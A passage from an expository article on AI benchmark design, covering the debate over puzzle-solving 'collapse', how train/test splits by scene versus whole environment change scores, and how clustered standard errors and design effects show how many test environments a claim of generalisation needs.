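In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that the models still collapsed on the remaining puzzles. The models failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, a puzzle solvable in 11 moves. On Hanoi with eight disks, they typically made their first illegal move around the 40th of 255, long before they could run out of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also rejected the use of programs, comparing it to letting a student use software in an exam on solving integrals by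 hand.

### Hard puzzles or long ones

Accuracy can fall sharply without a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each Hanoi move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it solves 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and 8% with eight, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Supplying the algorithm didn't help the models, which also suggests that their main difficulty was carrying out a long procedure rather than discovering one.

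A constant error rate can't fully explain the results. If half the attempts at eight disks go wrong by move 40, the error rate is about 1.7% per move. At that rate, a model would solve only 58% of five-disk puzzles, but Claude solved nearly all of them, so its error rate must have risen with the number of disks.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed an explanation for this pattern. Models decide which earlier tokens to use at each step through a mechanism called attention, and small inaccuracies in it add up over a long text. The model makes a mistake once the total passes a threshold. In general, their formula has one parameter for the amount of noise, r, and one for the number of ways to go wrong. If the second is two, it simplifies to

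accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is such that a model solves 90% of seven-disk puzzles, the formula predicts about 44% for eight disks and 13% for nine. Across eight kinds of task and 200,000 prompts, the general formula usually fitted the results of three models well, although it failed completely in one case. Raju and Netrapalli present this as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

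Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, draw the opposite conclusion from similar curves. They expect a model that follows an algorithm to get worse gradually and one that relies on rules of thumb to collapse abruptly. But they point out that small errors compound over the moves of a Hanoi solution and produce a sharp fall, so we can't tell the two kinds of model apart by an abrupt drop. They define the collapse point as the problem size at which accuracy falls fastest, but any declining curve has such a point, even a gradual one.

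### What survived re-testing

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each time from the disks' current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length was not the only problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without ever finishing.

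Restricting River Crossing to solvable puzzles changed the result completely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, the kind of puzzle the earlier models had failed. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few ways to get everyone across safely. The number of pairs was therefore a poor difficulty setting, and a curve plotted against it would have been hard to interpret when the boat size also changed, even if every puzzle had a solution.

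*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that models can solve far larger Hanoi puzzles if they don't have to do it in one attempt. Its system prompts a model for one move at a time, discards suspect responses, and repeats the prompt until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes. With 20 disks, the solution takes just over a million moves. If each vote is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, requiring a four-vote lead reduces the error rate to about one in 96 million moves. The result shows that a model can make each move reliably enough, but not that it can keep track of a long solution by itself.

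Code helps in a similar way. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that two leading models still failed on problems with many chained steps when they had no tools, but did much better when they could run programs. Whether a benchmark should allow code depends on its purpose. A company that wants correct schedules has no reason to forbid it, but a researcher has to forbid it to measure how long a model can work without making a mistake.

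In Utsho and colleagues' tests of nine puzzles, published in April 2026, models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were accurate on small puzzles but often lost more than half their accuracy beyond a certain size. These models are no longer the strongest. The newer GPT-6 Astra produced fully valid plans for 99% of the scenes in a motion-planning test described below, so the thresholds from 2025 are weak evidence of what current models can do.

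Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built *BeyondBench*, which generates 44 kinds of problem and has safeguards against the disputed faults. It uses solvers to check that each problem has a solution, accepts any valid answer and excludes problems whose answers would be too long for the model. For a model that can write 32,000 tokens, for example, it limits the Tower of Hanoi to eight disks, whose solution takes about 3,000 tokens and leaves ample room for reasoning. They tested 101 models, and the highest average they highlight on the hardest group of tasks was 56%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

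But if models that can write more receive larger puzzles, their scores aren't directly comparable with that of a model that stopped at eight disks. A fair ranking needs a set of sizes that all the models can attempt.

### The same task with one thing changed

Generators make it simple to match easy and hard instances, because a program's random choices depend on a starting number called a seed. A designer can generate a house twice from the same seed, once tidy and once cluttered, and the mug and the robot will start in the same places both times. This works only if the program places the clutter without changing its other random choices.

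*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs in Mind2Act World, a set of 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Each task has three difficulty levels, and each level runs in a "Clean" and a "Random" scene, which contain the same instance of the task but differ in clutter, materials and lighting. If a robot succeeds in the Clean scene but fails in the Random one, it can do the task, so the change of scene probably caused the failure, unless it was luck.

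Matching also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a robot attempts 100 matched pairs of clean and cluttered scenes, and succeeds in 60 of the clean scenes and 50 of the cluttered ones. If it succeeds only in the clean scene in 12 pairs and only in the cluttered scene in 2, the ten-point difference has a margin of error of about seven points. If the 100 clean and 100 cluttered scenes came from unrelated tasks, the margin would be about 14 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

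Comparing a pair of scenes shows only the combined effect of whatever the designer changed, and Mind2Act World changes three things at once. Huang and colleagues report that in the Random scenes, some robot control models mostly lose their ability to remember earlier events. The pairs show that the appearance of the scene matters, but testing whether lighting is responsible would require a third version that changes only the lighting.

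The benchmark's main comparison uses different tasks instead of matched ones. "Mind" tasks require memory but only simple movements, "Act" tasks require precise movements but state what to do, and "Mind2Act" tasks require both. The best system succeeded in 52.7%, 39.0% and 12.0% of episodes respectively. If the two abilities were independent and the combined tasks were no harder in other ways, the expected success rate on the combined tasks would be about 21%. Huang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to difficulty in combining reasoning with action. But the combined tasks also offer more opportunities to fail because they are longer, with demonstrations that average 100 seconds compared with 61 across the whole benchmark. Huang and colleagues also describe the tasks as simplified versions of real needs, such as remembering restaurant orders, that don't reproduce a complete workflow, so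 a robot's success rate on them is not an estimate of how it would do in a restaurant.

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Move*, try to separate difficulty from length. Their benchmark, LatentGUIWorld, consists of short computer tasks in matched pairs. In one pair, the agent drags a shape into its outline. In the easier version, the shape moves exactly as far as the mouse. In the harder version, the view is centred on the pointer and the mouse has an unknown sensitivity, which the agent must work out by moving it and watching the result. An agent with nine billion parameters initially succeeded in 41% of episodes in the harder version, and further training raised this to 92%, compared with 97% in the easier one. Neither version requires many steps, so tedium can't explain much of the original difficulty. But the harder version changes both the viewpoint and the sensitivity, so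 the pair doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Easy and hard tiers with a gap between them

Some benchmarks sort instances into tiers instead of matching them. In TVRBench, the benchmark in *Where to Look*, an agent is given a picture and must move until it sees exactly the same view. Objects serve as landmarks, so easy targets show at least nine and hard ones show three to six. The benchmark leaves out views with seven or eight objects so that a miscount of one can't move a task from one tier to the other. This gap also makes any effect of object count easier to detect, but the results can't show where between six and nine objects the difficulty changes.

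The table shows success rates for single rooms and for homes with several rooms, with 125 tasks in each group. The people attempted about 25 tasks per group. Both models received a list of their previous actions but not the earlier images.

| | Single room, easy | Single room, hard | Several rooms, easy | Several rooms, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% | 21.6% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
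| People | 100% | 88% | 88% | 96% |

Fewer visible objects made single-room tasks much harder for GPT-5 but no harder for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On tasks with several rooms, the models scored too low to compare the tiers, and people did slightly better on the "hard" tasks, by about two tasks out of 25. The number of visible objects is therefore not a general measure of difficulty.

A separate experiment identified a more important factor, the need to move to the right place. This was the main problem for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that solved about 6% of the single-room tasks. It succeeded in 80.5% when it only had to turn and look up or down, but in 10% when it only had to change position. The number of objects in the picture hardly measures how hard it is to move to the right place.

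### Scenes with a certified solution

In *SofaSpace* (Rong, Shi and Zheng, 2026), the model has to move one or more flat shapes through a tight space, like a sofa around a corner. Rong and colleagues included each of the 3,000 scenes only after verifying a complete solution, which they keep private as proof that the task is possible. Unlike selection by regret, this check lets the designer keep a scene that no current model can solve.

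The scoring program checks the whole movement, not just the positions the model lists, because a sofa can fit at two points without fitting in between. On 180 scenes with no moving obstacles, Claude Fable 5.1 gave correct start and end positions 97.2% of the time but a valid motion only 52.8%. Every scene has a certificate, so none of these failures can be due to an impossible task.

Certificates are harder to obtain when the model designs the space. The program then has to search for a motion and, like AIProbe's planner, may miss one that exists. Rong and colleagues tested the search on 942 model-designed layouts they knew were solvable, and it found a motion for 925 of them. At that rate, it would wrongly reject about 2% of solvable designs.

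GPT-6 Astra solved 99% of the motion-planning scenes, so the main set has no room left to measure improvements in the best model. A separate set of 534 harder tasks leaves a little more room. GPT-6 Astra scored 90.6% on it and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 47.2%. The harder set mixes planning tasks with questions about whether a given motion is valid, so its overall score can hide how much harder the planning has become. Grok 4.7 scored 49% on the main planning scenes, 7% on the harder set overall, and 2% on the harder set's planning tasks.

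The harder set contains more scenes that combine several obstacles, such as a tight corner and a gate that opens and closes. Weaker models generally did worse on scenes with more of these features, but GPT-6 Astra did better on them. Rong and colleagues caution against treating the features as calibrated difficulty levels.

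## The same data split by scene and by base environment

Even with good test instances, a benchmark designer has to decide which similar instances the models may train on. This choice can change a score by tens of points even when the task, data and model stay the same. Several groups have measured the effect by splitting one collection in more than one way. Some of their splits withhold only scenes from training, such as new recordings of familiar streets, while others withhold whole base environments.

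Models usually score lower in new base environments, where having memorized a place no longer helps. But those environments may also be harder, so these comparisons need to control for difficulty, as do comparisons between random and adversarial instances.

### Road maps that a model can remember

An online mapping model uses a car's cameras to draw nearby lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings without a prepared map. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) examined the two main datasets for this task, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Both keep training and test recordings separate, but the cars drove many of the same streets repeatedly. In nuScenes, 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples were within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, which covers a larger area, the figures were 45% and 42%.

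A model can do well on such samples by recognising a building or a traffic sign and reproducing the map it saw there during training. Some predictions are hard to explain any other way. MapTR, for example, drew a side road that none of the cameras could see and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. It drew neither when Lilja and colleagues trained it on other streets. They acknowledge that drawing a hidden line isn't always evidence of memory, since a model can sometimes infer a divider from the width of the road.

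They then made two new kinds of split. The "near" split tests models on different streets in the same cities, with a similar mix of districts in each set. The "far" split withholds whole cities or, in nuScenes, whole districts.

The scores are mean average precision (mAP). The model gives each line it draws a confidence, and a line counts as correct if it is close enough to a real line of the same type. Closeness is the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from points on each line to the nearest point on the other. Average precision (AP) then summarises, over the whole range of confidence, what share of the drawn lines are correct and what share of the real lines the model found. The calculation uses three distance limits, in metres:

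mAP = (AP_0.5 + AP_1.0 + AP_1.5) / 3

A divider drawn 0.8 metres from its true position therefore counts as wrong under the first limit and right under the other two. The final score averages the results for dividers, road edges and crossings.

| Method and dataset | Original split | Near split | Far split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2, nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| StreamMapNet, nuScenes | 74.4 | 27.9 | 21.3 |
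| MapTRv2, Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| StreamMapNet, Argoverse 2 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 46.6 |

MapTRv2 lost 46.5 points on nuScenes when it was tested on new streets, but only 10 on Argoverse 2. The far split lowered its scores by a further 5 points on nuScenes and 10 on Argoverse 2. The nuScenes far split is a limited test of new cities because the dataset covers only Boston and Singapore, and each version of the split tests models on some districts of Singapore after training them on others.

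Harder streets are unlikely to explain most of the loss on nuScenes, because the near split draws its training and test streets from all over the same cities. In another experiment that supports this, Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many samples from the same nuScenes recordings. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points with the original split but by at most 0.7 with the near split. The additional samples apparently helped the model memorize the training streets but hardly improved its performance on new ones.

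The methods mostly kept their ranking, so the original split was still a reasonable guide to which method was best, but it was a worse guide to why a method worked. An earlier study had found that MapTR did best with GKT, a technique for converting camera images into a view from above. On the near split of nuScenes, GKT scored 19.0, while two alternatives scored 20.6 and 21.0. On Argoverse 2, all three were within a point of each other. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as well had raised its score on the original nuScenes split from 56.6 to 59.8, but it made no significant difference on the near split of nuScenes and none at all on the near split of Argoverse 2.

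### New routes, new rooms and new houses

Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, studied an agent that follows written directions through photographed houses. It reached the goal on 56.1% of test routes in houses it had trained in and 47.5% in new ones. But nearly every point on the test routes in familiar houses was also on a training route. The agent's higher score there might have come from knowing the house in general or only from having been in the same spots.

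To separate these, Zhang and colleagues divided each training house with a line and retrained the agent on only the routes on one side. In a second version, they divided the houses by floor.

| Test routes | Houses divided by a line | Houses divided by floor |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing training routes | 58.9% | 62.5% |
| In unused parts of the same houses | 52.6% | 47.8% |
| In new houses | 46.7% | 42.4% |

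When a line divided the houses, about half of the total drop occurred within familiar houses. When the houses were divided by floor, almost three quarters of it did, so knowing one floor of a house helped little on another.

The agent also did worse farther from the training routes. In the houses divided by a line, it succeeded on 56% of the routes that stayed within 13 metres of a training route, but on 44% of those that went 22 metres or further away. It did no better in distant parts of a familiar house than in a new house. However, these groups of routes come from different sets of houses, so some of the differences may be due to the houses.

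Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent without vision, which had only the directions and the network of connected viewpoints. It succeeded on 38.5% of routes in familiar houses and 41.0% in new ones. The difference is within the margin of error, so the routes and directions in the new houses were not noticeably harder. Adding vision raised the success rate by almost 18 points in familiar houses but only 6.5 in new ones.

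A further experiment makes it unlikely that the new houses were harder to interpret visually, which an agent without vision can't test. Instead of detailed image features, the experiment gave an agent estimates of how much of each view belonged to each of 42 categories of object or surface. A small network made these estimates from the original image features. The agent succeeded on 52.6% of routes in familiar houses and 53.3% in new ones. The original gap therefore seems to have come from the agent's reliance on the particular look of the training houses.

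The problem also appears in Touchdown, a similar task set in city streets. Under the original split, the same type of agent completed about 14% of the test routes. When Zhang and colleagues divided the city by latitude instead, the agent completed 17.5% of the test routes in the part where it had trained and 5.3% in the rest.

### Physics puzzles from new templates

In a simulator, a designer can generate many instances from each template and withhold either some instances or the entire template. *PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) does both with physics puzzles. In the simpler version, an agent places a ball in a two-dimensional scene so that two particular objects touch after everything starts to move. This version has 25 templates with 100 puzzles each. The within-template test uses new puzzles from templates the agent trained on, and the cross-template test uses five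 templates it has never seen.

An agent can make up to 100 attempts at each puzzle. The score, called AUCCESS, gives more weight to early success:

AUCCESS = Σ_k w_k × s_k / Σ_k w_k, where w_k = log(k + 1) − log(k)

Here s_k is the percentage of puzzles solved within k attempts. The first ten attempts carry about half of the total weight.

A neural network trained to predict which placements would work scored 77.6 within templates and 36.8 across them. An agent that placed balls at random scored 13.7 and 13.0, so the withheld templates were about as easy to solve by luck as the familiar ones. Bakhtin and colleagues averaged over ten different splits, so the result doesn't depend on one unlucky choice of templates. When they let the network keep learning from its attempts during the cross-template test, it scored 56.2, recovering nearly half of the loss.

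Puzzles from one template can need different answers. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (2020) points out that a small change in a scene can turn a wrong placement into a correct one. A high within-template score therefore requires more than repeating a remembered answer. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best scores by late 2023 were 86 within templates and 56 across them.

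Recent work often tests general-purpose models without training them on the benchmark. *DeepPHY* (2025) therefore merges PHYRE's two test sets into one set of 1,000 puzzles. Merging them is reasonable as long as the models haven't seen PHYRE puzzles in their training data.

### Videos with new layouts

*CRAFT* (Ates, Atesoglu and colleagues, 2020) uses 20 layouts of ramps, platforms and baskets to generate 10,000 short videos of moving shapes. Models answer questions about the videos, such as whether a circle would still land in the basket if another object were missing. The easy split tests models on new videos, and the hard split tests them on layouts not seen in training.

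| What the model receives | Easy split | Hard split |
|---|---|---|
| Question only (LSTM) | 44.7% | 44.5% |
| Question and first frame (LSTM-CNN-F) | 49.1% | 40.6% |
| Question and video (LSTM-CNN-V) | 53.0% | 46.5% |
| Question and video (MAC-V) | 49.7% | 47.3% |
| Question and written list of events (BERT-D) | 86.2% | 84.9% |

The first and last rows are controls. The questions alone were no harder to answer on the hard split, and a model that read a list of the collisions and other events lost only 1.3 points. The events in the new layouts were therefore only slightly harder to reason about, and the video models lost points mainly because they had trouble recognising what was happening.

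LSTM-CNN-V, which saw the video, scored 8.3 points higher than the question-only model on familiar layouts, but only 2.0 points higher on new ones. The model that saw only the first frame did worse than the question-only model on new layouts, probably because it had learned which answers usually went with which layout. MAC-V also overtook LSTM-CNN-V on new layouts, by less than a point.

### When the withheld roads are simpler

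In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) divided about 45,000 recorded driving scenarios from Waymo in four ways. The models they tested predict where a car will go, and one measure of error is the distance from the car's actual end point to the nearest of six predicted ones. With a uniform random split, the average error was less than 1% higher on the test set than on the validation set. When Navarro and colleagues withheld the road layouts most distinct from the rest, it was 13% higher.

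The withheld layouts were mostly long, straight roads, which should be easier. One of the five models was a simple baseline that used only the car's own past movement, and its error was 4.6% lower on these layouts. The errors of the four full models were 8% to 37% higher, or 17% on average. The overall figure of 13% understates the effect on the full models because it includes the baseline's improvement.

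Another split held out the scenarios with the largest number of irrelevant road users and removed those road users from the test scenes. The average error was 21% higher on these scenes, but it was also 12% higher for the baseline, which never saw other road users. The cars' own movements were evidently harder to predict in these scenarios, so the unfamiliar traffic can't account for the whole 21% increase.

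### Robots that learn where things usually are

Some recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models often succeed in over 90% of episodes on popular simulated benchmarks. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) tested whether these models understand the instruction or have learned where each object usually is. A simulated arm had to grasp one of five objects on a table, such as an apple or a mug. In the first three conditions, each object had its own region of the table. The results table is for SmolVLA, a small, openly available model.

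| Where objects could appear | Grasped the right object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own region, 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Own region, 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Own region, 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere within 35 × 50 cm | 2% | 12% | 4% |

Emukpere and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each condition, so the conditions are not splits of the same data. The results still indicate how much of the 90% depended on tidy placement. Using ten times as many demonstrations in the last condition, 100,000 in total, didn't help.

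Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the model can still grasp but increasingly fails to choose the right object. Their figures only partly support this. With medium and large regions, the arm nearly always ended up near the right object and, when it grasped anything, usually grasped the right thing, so its main problem there was grasping. With fully random placement, only about one grasp in six was correct, roughly what chance would give with five objects. But even with a single object on the table, the model succeeded only 15% of the time, so its grasping had become much worse too.

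A second experiment did change the split. Each object appeared in three of five small regions during training and in the other two during testing. Success fell from 44% on familiar pairings to 0% on new ones, and the arm ended near the right object in only 2% of episodes. The model had trained with every object and every region, so harder-to-reach placements can't explain the drop.

All of this took place on one table in one base environment. Moving the test to new houses might not have revealed the problem. If mugs are in the kitchen in both the training and test houses, a robot that always heads for the kitchen will do well in both. A split by base environment prevents a model from relying on details specific to the training environments, but the model can still rely on patterns that the training and test environments share.

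*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses on LIBERO, a popular benchmark with 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97% in the original episodes to 60% when the camera was moved and 37% when the arm started in a different position. Rewording the instruction lowered it only to 82%, but not because the model understood language well. On one group of tasks, the model did about as well with no instruction. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the model tended to fetch the original one.

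The original 97% therefore measures performance on these 40 tasks in their usual arrangement and provides little evidence about whether the robot can follow instructions.

### Near-copies of one adversarial instance

To build a larger benchmark, Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 variants of the 40 tasks and removed those that all or most of several models solved. This left 10,030, or about 250 per original task. They then trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations of LIBERO tasks under varied conditions. The training cameras differed by 5° from those in the test. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with a changed starting position for the arm, which the new training data did not vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

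The camera result is useful evidence that varied training makes a model robust to nearby viewpoints on these 40 tasks. It doesn't show whether the model would be robust on a new task. Fei and colleagues could have tested that by withholding some tasks from training entirely.

Near-copies are a particular problem in adversarial sets, because one weakness can produce many failures in the same place. The earlier example had a pool of 6,000 episodes, 600 from each of ten houses. Suppose that half of the episodes in one house lead through the same glass door, and the reference robot fails all 300 of them. It also fails 10% of the other 5,700 episodes. The designer keeps these 870 failures, and 34% of them involve the glass door, compared with 5% of the pool.

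If the designer splits the failures by scene, with 16 of each house's 20 arrangements for training and four for testing, about 240 of the door episodes go into the training set and 60 into the test set. The furniture differs between the two sets, but the door is in the same place. A new robot could learn the location of this door and gain up to 34 points on the hard test set, but at most five on a random one. It would seem to have learned to deal with glass doors in general, though it might still walk into all the others.

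Smaller groups cause the same problem. If ten failures share a cause and a designer randomly assigns 20% of instances to the test set, the group has an 89% chance of ending up on both sides of the split. Automated searches are especially likely to produce such groups, because they often make small changes to an episode that already caused a failure. Human writers can produce them too. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, each writer asked five questions about a passage, so a split by question would put the same passage in both sets.

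The safest remedy is to assign whole houses, templates or passages to either training or test before selecting the failures. Designers can also measure how far each test instance is from the nearest training instance. In Lilja and colleagues' near split of nuScenes, a few test samples close to the boundaries still overlapped with training streets. Removing every test sample within 60 metres of a training sample lowered MapTRv2's score only from 26.2 to 25.8, so the remaining overlap had little effect on the score.

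The reference robot's training can also affect which houses supply the hard instances. Suppose it trained in half of the houses and fails 10% of episodes there but 30% in the others. Three quarters of its failures will then come from houses that were new to it. If the robots under test trained in the same houses as the reference robot, part of the gap between their random and adversarial scores will reflect unfamiliar houses. The designer can avoid this by reporting both scores separately for familiar and new houses.

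### Which split supports which claim

| Withheld from training | Example | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Some recordings or arrangements | Original nuScenes split | The model works in places where it has trained |
| Parts of each environment | Unused floors of training houses | It works in unexplored parts of familiar buildings |
| Whole environments | New houses, streets or puzzle templates | It works in new environments similar to those in the test |
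| A whole region or type of environment | New cities, unusual road layouts | It copes with environments that differ more from its training |
| Combinations of familiar elements | New pairings of object and region | It doesn't depend on those particular associations |

The same choices arise for agents that use websites, apps or code repositories.

A stricter split isn't always better. A delivery robot that will work in only one hospital should train there, and remembering the corridors is part of doing its job well. Testing it in other hospitals would probably understate its performance. Zhang and colleagues' agent did 12 points better on routes that crossed its training routes than in new houses, and the higher figure is the relevant one for a robot that never leaves the building. Likewise, a car that drives only in a district it has already mapped may legitimately recall the map.

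The right split can also differ between tasks that use the same data. Lilja and colleagues consider the original nuScenes split fair for detecting vehicles, because the same vehicle won't be in the same position in the training and test sets. That split fails for mapping because the lane markings stay where they are.

For the hospital robot, the test scenes should come from later days than the training scenes. If the designer assigned recordings at random, two from the same morning, with every bed and trolley in the same position, could end up in different sets. The test would then reward memorizing a layout that will have changed by the time anyone uses the robot.

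## How many environments a claim of generalisation needs

Even if whole houses are withheld from training, the test may include too few of them to support a claim about new houses. Suppose a robot succeeds in half of 1,000 episodes in ten houses it has never seen. If the same glass door causes many of its failures in one house, as in the earlier example, another hundred episodes there would add little information to the first hundred. The test therefore provides less information about other houses than 1,000 unrelated episodes would.

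### The design effect

Let the test have n episodes in total and m in each house. Each episode scores 1 or 0, with variance σ². Episodes in different houses are independent, while any two in the same house have correlation ρ and therefore covariance ρσ². The variance of the average score is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances, and because each episode shares its house with m − 1 others, there are n(m − 1) covariances:

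variance of the average = [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the episodes were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, a term the statistician Leslie Kish coined in 1965 for surveys.

With 100 episodes per house and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 1,000 episodes then carry as much information as about 92 independent ones (1,000 / 10.9). The standard error of the 50% score rises from 1.6 to 5.2 points, and the margin of error from about 3 to 10.

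A correlation of 0.1 means that the robot's underlying success rate varies between houses with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The table shows what other tests would achieve with the same correlation.

| Houses | Episodes per house | Equivalent independent episodes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 92 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 99 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 20 | 345 | 2.7 |
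| 100 | 10 | 526 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

Spreading the original 1,000 episodes over 100 houses instead of ten cuts the standard error by more than half, while running 10,000 episodes in the same ten houses barely reduces it.

The larger error applies only to claims about other houses. A company that will use the robot only in these ten houses doesn't need to know how much houses vary in general, so it can use the smaller error.

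### Clustered standard errors

Designers rarely know ρ in advance, but they can estimate its effect from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For each house, the analyst adds up the differences between the episodes' scores and the overall average. These differences mostly cancel out if the house is typical, but accumulate if the robot does unusually well or badly there. The analyst then combines the totals:

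clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) ]² )

Here s_ic is the score on episode i in house c, and s̄ is the overall average. If the robot scores 20, 35, 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60, 65 and 80% in the ten houses, the clustered standard error is 5.0 points. The method allows episodes in the same house to be correlated in any way, but it assumes different houses are independent.

Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three text benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, which asks only three or four. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation of 0.28 between versions of the same problem. The same calculation gives roughly 0.1 for RACE-H.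 According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most such correlations in education research are between 0 and 0.20. For houses, 0.1 is therefore a reasonable guess until a designer can estimate the correlation from real results.

Comparisons between models can be much more precise than the models' individual scores. Suppose a second robot attempts the same episodes and scores between 3 and 7 points lower in every house. Because a difficult house lowers both robots' scores, the clustered standard error of the difference is at most 0.7 points, although each robot's own score has a standard error of about 5 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to more than two models.

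### When there are too few environments to measure the error

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that tests based on clustered standard errors may find differences that aren't there far more often than they should. One reason is that the overall average is calculated from the same few houses, so their deviations from it are slightly too small. The usual correction, together with wider limits for small samples, raises the margin of error in the ten-house example from 9.8 to 11.9 points. MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend checking the result with a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by simulating many new datasets from the original one.

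*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a rule of thumb that the method needs about 50 clusters. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks with clustered questions and found that neither ordinary nor clustered intervals contained the true score as often as they should. A Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate did much better, but it had an advantage because the simulated data came from that same model.

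The method fails with a single house. The deviations from the average add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero however much the robot's success would vary in other houses.

The design effect also gives a rough answer to how many houses a test needs. For a score near 50% and a margin of error of five points,

number of houses = 384 × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / m]

With a correlation of 0.1 and 20 episodes per house, this gives 56 houses. Even with unlimited episodes per house, the test would need 39. If the correlation is 0.3, it needs 129 houses with 20 episodes each.

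### A thousand tasks in one home

*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can explore a simulated home and report hazards, such as paper next to a lit stove. It withholds one of three simulated homes from training and has 1,000 test tasks in that home, 250 in each of its four rooms. If the rooms were independent and results on tasks in the same room had a correlation of 0.1, these tasks would give as much information as about 39 independent ones. But the rooms are all in one home, so the sample size for a claim about new homes is one.

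The tasks also reuse the same locations. Annotators marked 136 possible hazard locations across the 12 rooms of the three homes, or about 11 per room, so the test's 3,000 hazards must reuse a few dozen locations many times.

The best model without special training had an F1 score of 34.7%, while a person scored 98% on a sample of 50 tasks. Training on two homes raised a small model's score on the third from 18.7% to 45.3%. That is good evidence that the training carried over to the third home, but a test on one home can't show how much the gain would vary between homes. Yao and colleagues could learn more by withholding each of the three homes in turn.

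They also conclude that the tendency to miss hazards is a weakness the models share. The human score makes it unlikely that the hazards were impossible to see. But every model inspected the same home, so a feature of its layout or graphics could have caused some of the shared failures.

### New rooms for validation and new rooms for testing

A designer who repeatedly uses a small set of new environments to choose between versions of a model can also overfit to that set. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem with ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows instructions such as "Put a chilled pan on the counter". ALFRED has one set of unseen rooms for validation and another for the final test. Kim and colleagues used the validation rooms to choose their model's design and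 training time, then submitted the best version for testing.

| Method | New rooms, validation | New rooms, test | Familiar rooms, validation | Familiar rooms, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 13.8% | 8.6% | 40.9% | 35.4% |
| ABP | 12.6% | 15.4% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| LWIT | 9.7% | 8.4% | 33.7% | 29.2% |

Their method scored highest on the validation rooms, but on the test rooms it scored well below ABP and about the same as LWIT. ABP improved from validation to test, so the test rooms weren't harder for every method.

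Kim and colleagues suggest that they fitted their choices to the look of the validation rooms. Luck probably contributed too. Their success rate varied by about 3 points between training runs with different random seeds, which is more than their 1.3-point lead over ABP. If ten equally good versions differ by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best one will look about 2.3 points better than it is, which is another case of regression to the mean.

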